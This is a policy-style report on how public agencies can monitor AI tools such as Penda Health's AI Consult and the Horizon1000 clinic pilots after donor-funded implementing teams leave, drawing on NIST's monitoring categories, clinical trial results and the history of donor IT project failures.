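# Monitoring AI systems in public services after the outside implementing team has left

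## What is post-deployment monitoring, and who does it?

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system, or of its effects on the people it serves, after the system has entered real use. A clinic that compares a diagnostic tool's advice with later laboratory results is doing it, and so is a benefit office whose staff recheck some automated refusals by hand. Many public bodies get their AI systems from outsiders. Typically, a donor pays, a charity or contractor installs the system, and a technology company supplies the model. These outsiders usually leave after a fixed period. Few studies have followed an AI system through that departure, so most evidence on what happens to oversight afterwards comes from related areas, mainly donor-funded IT projects, automated welfare systems that harmed people, and the work of public auditors.

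One such arrangement is now under way in African primary care. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a pilot to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. They committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*, 2026). The tools' tasks include triage (sorting patients by urgency), referrals and follow-up planning (Zawya). Rwanda comes first, with a test in more than 50 clinics (Africanews, 2026). Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria are to follow (Cullinan, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*, 2026).

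It is hard to tell from outside how far the programme has got. Six months after the launch, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026), a reprint from the Kigali newspaper *The New Times*, still described the 1,000 clinics as a plan and Rwanda as the pilot, and gave no count of clinics reached. On a visit to Rwanda that week, Bill Gates spoke of the country working with the foundation and AI providers "to explore" how AI can strengthen the health system, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). As of early December 2026, no later count seems to be public.

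OpenAI's announcement promised to learn openly and to judge success by what improves care, but it also did not describe how the tools would be monitored after the programme ends in 2028, or who would do it. No such plan appears to have been published since, though the partners may well have one, and a pilot in its first year can reasonably leave some of this open. Still, the risk was visible from the start. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, noted that earlier technology projects in developing countries had struggled once the initial funding waned, and that stretched health systems may find it hard to cover AI's maintenance costs. (The Gates Foundation supports a series at Semafor, which published the article.) Cullinan reported a related worry from Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Sands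 said it is easier to develop tools than to find people who can use them.

Horizon1000 accounts for a small part of the money now going into such systems. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years, about 40% of it on health care, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). Individual grants also have end dates. A $3.7 million grant to deploy AI tools in Kenyan primary care runs for 35 months, until about the middle of 2029, according to the foundation's grant record, *AMREF Health Africa* (2026).

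Some of the new money pays for research into whether the tools work. The programme described in the Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) will fund randomised trials, implementation studies and economic analyses of AI health tools, with open-access findings. This research can give a health ministry a first measure of how well a tool performs. But a trial covers particular clinics over a particular period, so its result doesn't guarantee how the tool will perform three years later, with different staff and perhaps a different version of the model.

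### The people and the terms

The rest of this report uses the example of a made-up benefit office that pays a monthly allowance to poor households in one district. A charity uses a donor's money to send engineers for two years to install an AI system. The system estimates each applicant's income from the application form and employment records, then recommends payment or refusal. A caseworker makes the final decision.

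The charity's engineers are the *implementing team*, the outside people who install the system, adapt it to local forms and records, and maintain it at first. The benefit office is the *operating agency*, the public body that runs the system after the engineers leave. European Union law calls this role the "deployer". The *provider* is the company that developed the system and put it on the market. A system can have more than one provider. If a local firm builds an eligibility tool on a large company's language model, the firm is responsible for the tool and the large company for the model, but the benefit office may have a contract only with the firm.

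*Handover* is the transfer of the system's operation, accounts, documents and costs from the implementing team to the operating agency. It may happen in one day or in stages, and some parts may never be transferred. For example, the agency could be paying the monthly hosting bill while the only administrator account still belongs to an engineer who has taken another job.

An *incident* is an event in which the system's behaviour harmed someone or could have. Suppose a fruit picker who works three months a year applies during the harvest, and the system treats the current wage as year-round income and recommends refusal. If the caseworker agrees, that is an incident. It is also an incident if the caseworker spots the mistake and approves the payment, because a colleague could miss the same mistake the next day. Offices that count only actual harm will miss warnings that come before anyone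 is harmed. However, the US researchers whose work the next part describes found that "AI incident" is a fairly new term without a clear meaning, and that each public incident database applies its own criteria.

*Ground truth* is the correct answer against which someone checks the system's output. In the benefit office, it is the household's real income, which the office rarely sees. The office may learn it from a home visit, an appeal, or tax records that arrive a year late, but these sources are slow or cover only some households. In other services, the usual source of ground truth is missing. The Global Fund has used AI to read tuberculosis screening images in refugee camps in Chad because the camps had no radiologists, Sands said in remarks that Cullinan reported. The lack of radiologists is a good reason to use the tool, but it also means that nobody there can check its reading of an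 image, so any check has to come from another source, such as a laboratory test.

### Six kinds of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-4, is the most systematic recent attempt to map the field. It was published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, so Rwanda's test clinics already count. It defines "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not. It covers only the system and the components that interact directly with it, and leaves out broader social and economic indicators. That scope is too narrow for a public service, since a benefit system can run exactly as its makers intended while eligible families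 go without money.

They sort monitoring into six kinds, which they admit overlap. The examples below are for the benefit office.

| Kind | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | A caseworker visits 20 randomly chosen applicants a month and compares their real income with the system's estimate. |
| Operational | Is the service steady across its infrastructure? | A clerk logs the hours when the system is down and the days when employment records fail to arrive. |
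| Human factors | Are the outputs clear and useful to the people who work with them? | A supervisor counts how often each caseworker overrides a recommendation, and asks why. |
| Security | Is the system open to attack or misuse? | A supervisor closes the accounts of former staff and looks for batches of applications with suspiciously identical answers. |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant laws and rules? | A legal officer checks that refusal letters carry the reasons and appeal notice that the law requires. |
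| Large-scale impacts | What are the wider effects on people? | The office compares approval rates between villages and asks whether eligible families have stopped applying. |

Most of these examples need no engineer. The main difficulties are time, access and the lack of anything to compare with. For functionality, Rao and colleagues list missing ground truth, the cost of following performance over long periods, and the difficulty of detecting drift. Drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when the world or the incoming data changes and the system does not. They cite Dolin and colleagues, who describe correct answers after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". An office that never measured accuracy at the start also cannot tell whether this year's error rate is higher than it was then.

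Complaints provide some information, but they are a poor substitute for measurement. One workshop participant warned that people ignore automated requests for feedback unless they are unhappy. Dai and colleagues, whom NIST also cites, point out that people may not report a problem if reporting is a burden or if they do not know they can. The fruit picker may not know that software played a part in the refusal. Incident records can miss a harm spread over thousands of people because it may not be visible in any single case, which is the reason to treat large-scale impacts as a separate category.

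The NIST document is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult. It does not establish how common each difficulty is or which monitoring methods catch the most errors, since it includes no tests of methods. The work began in April 2025 with 23 papers and a draft set of categories. Three online workshops followed in April and May, one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and a larger one with 157 attendees. The literature review grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and are close to verbatim.

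The paper's main finding is that the field is immature. It describes best practices, validated methods and common terms as "nascent". Participants said they lacked standards to monitor against and were unsure what to measure, and one asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. The workshops also discussed human factors more than the published papers did, which the paper suggests may be because research has neglected the subject. The benefit office therefore has no proven procedure to copy. If a vendor offers it a monitoring dashboard, someone still has to find out whether the dashboard would have caught the fruit picker's case.

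The document's focus on generative AI, which produces text or images, limits how far it applies to a small public agency, although it describes its concepts as relevant to other kinds of AI. Some of its concerns don't apply to simpler systems. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, whereas a fixed formula for estimating income always gives the same figure for the same inputs, whether or not that figure is right. The problem with ground truth applies to both.

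The larger limit is that the six kinds of monitoring presuppose an organisation with staff to do the measuring. Rao and colleagues name cost, hiring and training as barriers, and quote a participant who feared that organisations short of AI experts would end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". They also cite Engler's judgement that many US federal agencies lack critical capacity to oversee algorithms. But their discussion is about organisations that could hire or train someone if they paid for it, and a district office with eight caseworkers and no technical post has much less capacity than that.

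### Noticing, deciding and correcting

The NIST workshops left open the question of who should do the monitoring. Participants raised it several times, along with another question that matters more after a handover: "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Developers do not know how customers use their model unless the customers monitor it and share what they learn, as Bommasani and colleagues observe in work that the NIST paper cites. Sharing this information without consent may be unlawful, because activity logs can contain personal data. The benefit office holds the case files and meets the applicants, while the provider understands the model, so neither has all the knowledge that monitoring requires.

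The word "monitoring" often covers three separate tasks. Someone has to notice an error, someone has to decide whether it matters, and someone has to be able to correct it.

Even a systematic error is hard to notice. Suppose the office handles 400 applications a month, 50 for each of its eight caseworkers, and used to refuse 26% of them. The mistake about seasonal wages now adds 16 wrongful refusals a month. Each caseworker sees only two of these among about fifteen refusals, and two odd cases look like bad luck. Somebody would notice the pattern only by putting all eight caseworkers' cases together, or by checking a random selection against the applicants' real incomes.

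Deciding whether an error matters takes a baseline and some judgement. Refusals have gone from 104 a month to 120. With 400 applications, chance alone would typically move the monthly count by about nine in either direction, so one month at 120 is only suggestive. Three such months in a row would be hard to put down to chance. Even then, the rise may not be an error, since the district may have grown richer. Nor can anyone tell from the figures alone whether 16 families a month are reason enough to suspend a system that speeds up payment for hundreds of others. A named person needs the authority to make that decision. Workshop participants also saw this gap. They asked for thresholds that would trigger a review, and one said it was unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly.

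To correct the error in how the system treats seasonal wages, someone must alter its rules or retrain its model. After the handover, the provider may be the only one able to do this, and its contract may not cover the work. A law can require the office to monitor the system without giving it any means of changing the software. But the office can often stop following the recommendations for seasonal workers and assess those applications by hand. It can also reopen the old refusals without an engineer, provided that someone kept a record of which applications the system assessed and what it recommended.

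## What work stops when the implementing team leaves?

For two years, the charity's engineers find and fix many of the system's problems for the benefit office. When Tuesday's employment records do not arrive, they notice and phone the ministry that sends them. When a caseworker asks why the system recommended refusing benefits to a widow with no income, they look into it. Their contract probably covers "support" in general terms and lists few of these tasks, so when the engineers leave, the office may not know what it has to take over.

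### Seven jobs and how soon they are missed

The timings below are estimates from how such systems work, since no study appears to have measured them.

| Job | What happens if nobody takes it over | When the trouble starts |
|---|---|---|
| Paying cloud and model bills | The supplier cuts off the service, and caseworkers go back to deciding by hand. | Within a few months, and everyone notices. |
| Repairing data feeds | The system estimates income from missing or old records. | The day a feed breaks or changes format, though staff may not notice for months. |
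| Reading logs | Nobody sees a pattern of errors that runs across caseworkers. | At once, with no outward sign. |
| Answering complaints and questions | Caseworkers stop reporting odd results because nothing happens when they do. | Within weeks. |
| Adjusting thresholds and rules | The system applies last year's rules, or flags so many cases that caseworkers ignore it. | At the next change in the rules or the caseload. |
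| Testing new model versions | The provider changes the model and its answers shift, or retires it and the tool stops working. | On a date the provider chooses. |
| Coaching staff | New caseworkers follow every recommendation or none. | Gradually, as trained staff leave. |

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has documented this work unusually well. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Since 2024 these clinicians have had AI Consult, a tool that runs on an OpenAI language model. The version introduced in January 2025 reads the clinician's notes during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can reject the advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and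 colleagues, 2025) describes what it took to make the tool usable.

Much of that work concerned thresholds. In early tests, the tool kept raising red alerts because clinicians had left out parts of the patient's history. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinics' way of working too much, so the team relaxed the threshold. In a tool like this, a threshold consists of written instructions with examples, so a local clinician could in principle edit it without an engineer. The instructions also contain a summary of clinical guidelines. When the health ministry revises a guideline, someone has to update the summary and then check how the change affects the alerts.

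People found other faults only by going to look. Penda's staff watched clinicians work at every clinic and found that the advice often arrived too late because so many clinicians were now using the tool at once. Testing before the launch had not revealed the delay, and reading the text of the advice would not have revealed it either. The team rewrote the code and brought the average response time under three seconds.

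Speed also complicates the testing of new models. Penda built AI Consult to switch models easily, and chose OpenAI's GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly. Slower reasoning models may give better advice, but Penda judged that advice has to arrive in time for clinicians to act on it. Whoever replaces the model after a handover would therefore need to test the new model's speed in a busy clinic as well as its answers.

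Someone also has to read what the tool produces, because its users' ratings are a poor guide to its errors. Between February and October 2024, clinicians using an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when asked, rated 31% of its answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). But physicians who reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September of that year judged that the tool had given potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, or 7.8% (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). In 67 of those 115 visits, some or all of that advice reached the clinician's final notes, though follow-up reviews found no patient who was harmed.

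Penda's own audit of 100 random cases, soon after the launch of that version, found no unsafe advice. The difference between that result and the later review's is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, and the later review covered only the tool's longest type of answer. A clean audit by the people who installed a system therefore gives the agency that inherits it little assurance that the system is safe.

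Data feeds need the same attention, and a broken one may produce no complaints. If the employment records arrive with wages in a column that the benefit system does not read, every applicant looks poor, so the system recommends payment and no applicant objects. At Penda, the field for the patient's main complaint was missing from the study data after 9 April 2025. The researchers noticed because they were analysing those data, and they left later visits out of their results on history-taking.

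The cost of running the model may be the easiest item to hand over. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about four US cents per patient. At Penda's 400,000 or so visits a year, that is roughly $16,000. This excludes the records system, internet connections and the salaries of everyone who did the work described above. A public agency also might not get the free computing credits and technical guidance that OpenAI gave Penda during the tool's development.

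### What active support changed at Penda

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. At each clinic, Penda randomly chose half the clinicians to see the alerts. For the others, the tool ran in "shadow mode", recording its alerts without showing them. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, then graded a random sample of 5,666 visits. During the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues. OpenAI funded the study and employs several of its authors.

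The first month went less well. Clinicians were trained at the start but got little encouragement afterwards. Penda's managers tracked the share of visits "left in red", those that ended with the tool's last signal still red on at least one part of the visit. Clinicians who could see the alerts left almost as many visits in red as those who could not. The managers checked the alerts, found them generally sound, and began what the paper calls "active deployment" on 1 March.

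The work consisted mostly of people talking to each other. At each clinic, a respected colleague explained the tool and coached others every week. Managers tracked how each clinician responded to alerts, told clinicians how they ranked against their peers, and praised those who used the tool well. In training sessions, clinical leaders went through real cases in which an alert had improved care. They also coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicine.

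| Measure | First month (30 January to 28 February) | Active deployment (1 March to 18 April) |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, clinicians with the tool | 35–40% at the start | fell to 20% |
| Visits left in red, clinicians without it | 35–40% at the start | about 40% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |
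| Reduction in history-taking errors | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Reduction in errors in ordering tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The intervals for diagnosis and treatment include zero in the first month, when the tool may have made no difference to either, but exclude it during active deployment. However, the intervals for the two periods overlap, so chance could explain part of the improvement, and the effect on ordering tests did not grow. The change in the left-in-red rate is a clearer sign that clinicians had begun to act on the alerts.

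Other things changed besides coaching. During the first month Penda also adjusted the thresholds and fixed the slow responses, and clinicians got more practice with the tool over time. The death of one infant shows why the engineering mattered. The infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult issued several red alerts that recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably and Penda was not yet tracking who acknowledged them.

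Even with this much attention, the clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates began to slip back towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suggest that they had disengaged. Clinicians also had a practical reason to skip alerts, since the median visit took about 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it. A Penda clinical officer quoted in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a reprint of an NPR story, said that her team may see five or six patients an hour. If nobody asks about ignored alerts, a clinician with a full waiting room could easily start ignoring more of them, although no one has measured how fast that happens.

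In a trial in Rwanda, where Horizon1000 is starting, a successful tool came with a lot of support. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which tested a rule-based tool for treating sick children at 32 health centres. Among consultations that followed the study procedure, nurses with the tool prescribed antibiotics in 24.5%, compared with 70.5% at centres without it. Prescribing stayed fairly low over ten months. But the project also supplied IT support, extra laboratory materials and mentors who reviewed a dashboard of prescribing rates with staff. Even with this help, nurses used the tool in only about 70% of consultations. The results give little indication of what they would do without the mentors.

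### Better decisions and unchanged outcomes

In the 2026 trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues measured whether patients got better. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

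Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. But the two groups were spread differently across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of patients in the tool group and 9% of the others. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no clear effect on patients, though a modest benefit remains possible.

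Yet the clinicians' decisions, as recorded in their notes, did improve. A panel of Kenyan family physicians assessed the notes from 2,000 visits and was more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the tool.

These findings are compatible because most wrong decisions in primary care do not lead to a bad outcome within two weeks. One of the trial's authors explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients have conditions that clear up on their own. The 2025 study's figures imply about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one such error in 20 led to a treatment failure, the tool would prevent three or four failures per 1,000 visits, out of a usual total of about 20. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but could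 easily miss this smaller drop. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The grades may also overstate the improvement in care. Physicians in both studies graded written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the 2025 study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some notes could have earned better grades because they were fuller, even though the treatment was much the same.

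Clinicians' uneven response to alerts probably also weakened any benefit. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. When the panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts, it considered 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20% of those cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Penda's regular audits and feedback continued throughout the trial, and the trial measured different things from the 2025 study, so it is not an "unsupported" counterpart to that study.

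Outcome rates will usually be too insensitive to show an agency that a tool has developed a fault. A clinic with 500 visits a month would expect about ten treatment failures. If a fault pushed the total to 15, the increase would be hard to recognise, because chance alone would produce 15 or more about one month in twelve. Counting failures is also laborious. The trial's research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and fewer than 40% of patients in the 2025 study answered Penda's routine follow-up calls on day 8.

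Patients' behaviour can even be misleading about the quality of care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients may have been content because they got the medicine they expected. A clinic that judged its care by patients' satisfaction, or by whether they came back, could mistake overprescribing for good care.

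Checking decisions directly makes more sense. For example, a physician could grade a small random sample of notes each month. The left-in-red rate is easier to collect, and it was informative in 2025, when physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the tool's last signal on the diagnosis was red and in 21% where it was green. But the tool produces that signal, so if a new model version gave worse advice, clinicians who followed it could lower the rate while making worse decisions. Somebody would therefore have to repeat the comparison with physicians' grades after each change of model. Serious harms still deserve individual review. The infant's death would barely have changed any monthly average, but a review of the case found that the tool's alerts would probably have averted or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed them.

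### What happened when support ended elsewhere

Neither Penda study withdrew the implementing team, so neither measures the effect of its departure. Penda runs the clinics, and its own quality and IT staff, who stayed throughout, did much of the team's work. During the trial, for example, someone found and corrected a configuration error that had given the tool to clinicians in the comparison group. The difference between February and March 2025 shows what may happen when support increases. Removing that support would not necessarily undo the gain, because clinicians also learned from the tool. Among those who used it, the share of visits in which its first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests they were making fewer mistakes before any alert appeared.

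No published study appears to have followed a health AI tool after its implementing team left. Obong'o and colleagues note that there is also little research on what happens to care when such a tool is withdrawn. The closest evidence comes from simpler digital tools.

In Ondo State, Nigeria, a project gave 62 health facilities tablets with training videos and an app that kept patient records and guided diagnosis. Thirty-seven of the facilities had no mobile internet and relied on satellite links. The project planned on two years of funding and then another two, until 2021, but it ended in March 2019. *Sustainability of the Effects and Impacts of Using Digital Technology* (Akeju, Okusanya and colleagues, 2022), which draws on a return visit a year after the project closed, reports that the satellite links at all 37 facilities were off by August.

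Staff went back to paper. One health worker said local government officers could no longer see her facility's figures on their dashboard, so she now had to send them the registers each month. The connection that carried patient records had also given these supervisors a timely view of the facility's work, so the failure affected them as well as the clinic.

Some of the training lasted. Births that staff monitored with a partograph, a chart for tracking labour, rose from 864 to 1,781 at the project's facilities between the two evaluations but fell at the comparison facilities. Staff had learned to use the chart from the videos and could keep using it without a connection. The evidence is limited because Akeju and colleagues interviewed only 24 people and asked them for stories of significant change, which may have favoured successes. A non-digital health project in Uganda had similarly mixed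 results. Four years after its funding ended, health workers had kept their clinical knowledge, but regular supervision had declined, according to *Medium-to-long term sustainability of a health systems intervention to improve service readiness*.

A tool can also fall out of use for trivial reasons. In *GP perspectives on a computer-assisted strategy to support PPI deprescribing*, family doctors describe a program that helped them reduce unnecessary prescriptions of stomach-acid drugs. Most stopped using it after the study. Some felt they had learned all they could from it, but in at least one case nobody had reinstalled it after a licence renewal.

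Checking a tool seems harder to hand over than using it. A child-health app for community health workers in the Amazon was in full use after ten months of support, when the research team ended its monthly visits. The workers kept using it on home visits, and their supervisors kept checking how well they used it. But *The Use of Implementation Science Tools* reports that supervisors in three communities still could not upload, download, organise or interpret the app's data, so a member of the implementation team had to stay in touch with them.

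## What happened to donor-funded IT systems after the donors left?

Donors paid for government computer systems in poorer countries long before AI tools were available. Most of these systems were databases, such as health registers, tax records and payrolls. They made no predictions, but they went through the same kind of handover.

### How Heeks classifies failure

In a 2002 article, *Information Systems and Developing Countries*, Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester gave a widely used account of three ways that information systems fail. In a total failure, nobody ever puts the system into use, or its users abandon it at once. In a partial failure, people use the system, but it misses its main goals or has serious unwanted effects. In a sustainability failure, the system works at first, but people abandon it after a year or so.

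Heeks gives the example of a project in South Africa's North-West Province that gave remote rural communities touch-screen information kiosks. People liked them at first, but nobody updated the content or added local material. People stopped using the kiosks, and their owners removed them within a year.

Heeks (1998), in *Information Technology, Government and Development*, described systems that people abandon when "the donor agencies, organisational champions or consultants move on to fresh pastures". An organisational champion is an insider who pushes for the system, such as a keen deputy director, so a system can lose support when that person leaves, even if the donor stays. Heeks also described replication failure, in which a successful pilot does not work on a larger scale, which is a risk for any programme that starts with 50 clinics and plans for 1,000.

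Whether a system looks successful also depends on when someone evaluates it. Heeks pointed out in 2002 that a system that succeeds now may fail later. An evaluator who visited the kiosks in their third month would have reported that people liked them.

### The seven gaps, worked through one project

Heeks attributes failure to the gap between a system's design and the conditions in which people use it. Every design rests on assumptions about the users' records, equipment, skills and budget. The further these assumptions are from the truth, the greater the risk of failure. He expects large gaps when a government adopts a system from a private company, when a developing country adopts one from a rich country, or when designers assume officials will behave more rationally and less politically than they do.

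Heeks measures the gap along seven dimensions: information, technology, processes, objectives and values, staffing and skills, management systems and structures, and other resources, chiefly time and money. Tonga's Digital Government Support Project, which ran from 2019 to May 2025 on a World Bank grant of about $4.6 million, illustrates them. It linked the register of births and deaths to the national ID system, upgraded the government's web portal and put birth and death registration online. Narimatsu's *Digital Government Support Project* reviews the project for the Independent Evaluation Group, the Bank's own evaluators. Its findings cover all seven dimensions, although it does not use Heeks's scheme.

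| Dimension | What the plan needed | What the project found |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Figures on how many women used the online services and how satisfied users were | Privacy safeguards kept the system from recording users' sex, and only five people answered the satisfaction question. |
| Technology | A central national ID system and a shared government cloud | The plan had not specified the ID system well enough. The project switched to a design that checks identity against several existing sources. |
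| Processes | Offices that exchange records electronically | Most services ran on paper, and each office worked in its own way. |
| Objectives and values | Ministries that pursue one common plan | The government changed repeatedly. Work sped up only when the Prime Minister's Office took over in 2023 and brought the ministries into line. |
| Staffing and skills | Local staff able to run and extend the systems | Local IT capacity was limited, although 217 officials received cybersecurity training. |
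| Management systems and structures | A settled home for the systems | Responsibility moved from the finance ministry to the Prime Minister's Office, and to another ministry after the project closed. |
| Other resources | Enough time before closing, and money afterwards | The pandemic, a volcanic eruption and a tsunami caused delays. The portal opened one week before the project closed, and nobody had secured long-term funding. |

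Tonga's project is not known to have failed. Its two online services cut processing times by 79%, the receiving ministry set aside money for immediate running costs, and a telephone company was preparing to connect to the identity system after the project closed. The project had the time and money to change the technology and redesign how offices registered births, but gaps in staffing, management and long-term funding remained when it ended.

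An implementing team can also hide those three gaps while it is present. In the benefit office, the charity's engineers supply the missing skills and the donor supplies the missing money, so the system seems to suit the office. Before a handover, Heeks's dimensions are therefore most useful if the agency uses them to assess conditions the day after the team leaves, including how many people will be able to repair a data feed and whose budget will pay for the hosting.

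The scheme explains past failures too easily. Almost any project departs from its plan on several of the seven dimensions, so someone who knows that a project failed can always find a gap to blame. To show that the gaps predict failure, researchers would have to score projects at the start and then follow them for years. In *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail*, Heeks offers a step-by-step guide for assessing risk in advance and one real case of its use, but this falls short of such a test.

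Later research has identified more causes of failure but done little to rank them. Nyansiro, Mtebe and Kissaka (2021), in *E-Government Information Systems (IS) Project Failure in Developing Countries*, applied the seven dimensions to the published literature and found 18 causal factors with 181 root causes. Poorly specified system requirements accounted for 22 of the root causes, poor project management for 19, and missing or incomplete features for 16. All three concern how a system is built, and researchers seem to know much more about why projects fail at that stage than about what happens to a system a few years after it is finished.

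### How often do such projects fail?

Heeks wrote in 2002 that nobody knew for certain what happened to these systems. He relied on a few studies that each covered several projects. *Informatics in Africa* (Moussa and Schware, 1992) drew lessons from the World Bank's experience there. According to Heeks, almost all the projects were partial failures, often because they did not last. A study of donor-funded IT projects in China, which he had worked on, classed every one as a partial failure. Other researchers reported widespread partial failure among expensive health information systems in South Africa, and one described failure as the norm in Thai government.

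These studies point the same way, but Heeks warned that they were a weak basis for estimating any general rate, because most of the literature consisted of single case studies and evaluations were scarce. He said that academics wanted to evaluate projects but lacked the money, and that the organisations that could fund evaluations were often unwilling to. This could bias the evidence in either direction, since donors may prefer to publicise successes and researchers may find failures more interesting to write about.

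The best-known number in this field is less certain than its frequent use suggests. In the 1998 workshop report, Heeks offered a "guesstimate" that up to 80% of public-sector IT applications fail in some way, but his abstract in the same document says "quite possibly at least 80%", which makes 80% the minimum rather than the maximum. The figure also includes partial failures and covers public-sector IT in general, with no separate figure for systems that donors had left.

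The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* (2016) gives similar figures for government IT projects: about 30% total failures, 50 to 60% partial failures and fewer than 20% successes. The Bank took these estimates from a later work by Heeks and from reports by the Standish Group, a US research firm, so they are not fully independent of his earlier figures. The same passage cites a survey of US projects that found success rates of 59% in retail, 27% in manufacturing and 18% in government. Governments in rich countries also struggle with IT, so the departure of a donor can explain only part of the poor record.

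The World Bank's ratings of its own projects are the largest set of comparable judgements. The Bank financed roughly 530 IT projects in more than 100 countries between 1995 and 2015, and rated 27% of them (about 140) "moderately unsatisfactory" or worse. That share was in line with the Bank's projects of all kinds, but only 35% of IT projects earned "satisfactory" or better, compared with 56% of all projects. That leaves about 38% of IT projects rated "moderately satisfactory", compared with roughly 17% of all projects.

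A World Bank blog post describes the same ratings more negatively. It puts the unsatisfactory share at "almost a third" and describes the projects as worse than typical. The original figures only partly support that comparison, because IT projects were much less likely than others to get the top grades but about as likely to go badly.

The ratings were better in countries with stronger government institutions, according to another World Bank post. This is a correlation, and strong institutions could help a project in ways such as better procurement or more skilled staff. But it raises the possibility that, in programmes like Horizon1000, the agencies that most need an outside team are also the least able to manage once it leaves.

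### What a rating at project close can show

The World Bank's figures contradict Moussa and Schware's bleak summary less than they seem to. The two cover different periods and regions and use different standards. The Bank also rates a project at about the time its funding ends, whereas a sustainability failure by definition comes later. A system could be correctly rated "satisfactory" and still be out of use two years later.

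The Tongan rating shows what goes into such a grade. The evaluators considered whether the project's objective was relevant, whether the project achieved it, and whether it spent its money efficiently. In June 2023, with the project behind schedule, the Bank and the government had lowered two of the targets. The evaluators therefore graded the project twice. Against the original targets it was "moderately unsatisfactory", worth 3 points on a six-point scale, and against the revised ones it was "satisfactory", worth 5. They weighted the grades by the share of money spent before and after the change:

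3 × 0.338 + 5 × 0.662 ≈ 4.32

This rounds to 4, or "moderately satisfactory". The Bank staff who ran the project had proposed a straight "satisfactory".

The lower target for portal visits turned a clear miss into a success. The original plan called for 12,000 visits a year and the revised plan for 6,000. Visits had reached 6,655 by the time the Bank wrote its completion report. There were good reasons for the revision, since the project had less time left and a different technical design. But a reader who sees only the final grade cannot tell how much of it is due to lower targets rather than to what people built.

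The evidence on user satisfaction was even thinner. All five people who answered the satisfaction question were satisfied, so the project scored 100% against a target of 70%. Even if the five had been a random sample, a portal that satisfied only 60% of its users would produce that result about one time in 13. The unit that managed the project had since dissolved, and no one collected more answers. Narimatsu acknowledges these limits and rates the project's monitoring and evaluation "modest".

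The review lists the unsettled mandates, the lack of long-term funding and the shortage of local IT skills as risks to what the project achieved, but in a separate part that does not affect the grade. For an agency about to take over a system, that part is more useful than the rating. A completion rating is reasonable evidence that someone delivered a working system, but it is weak evidence that anybody will still be maintaining it three years later. A published list of 530 such ratings has the same limit.

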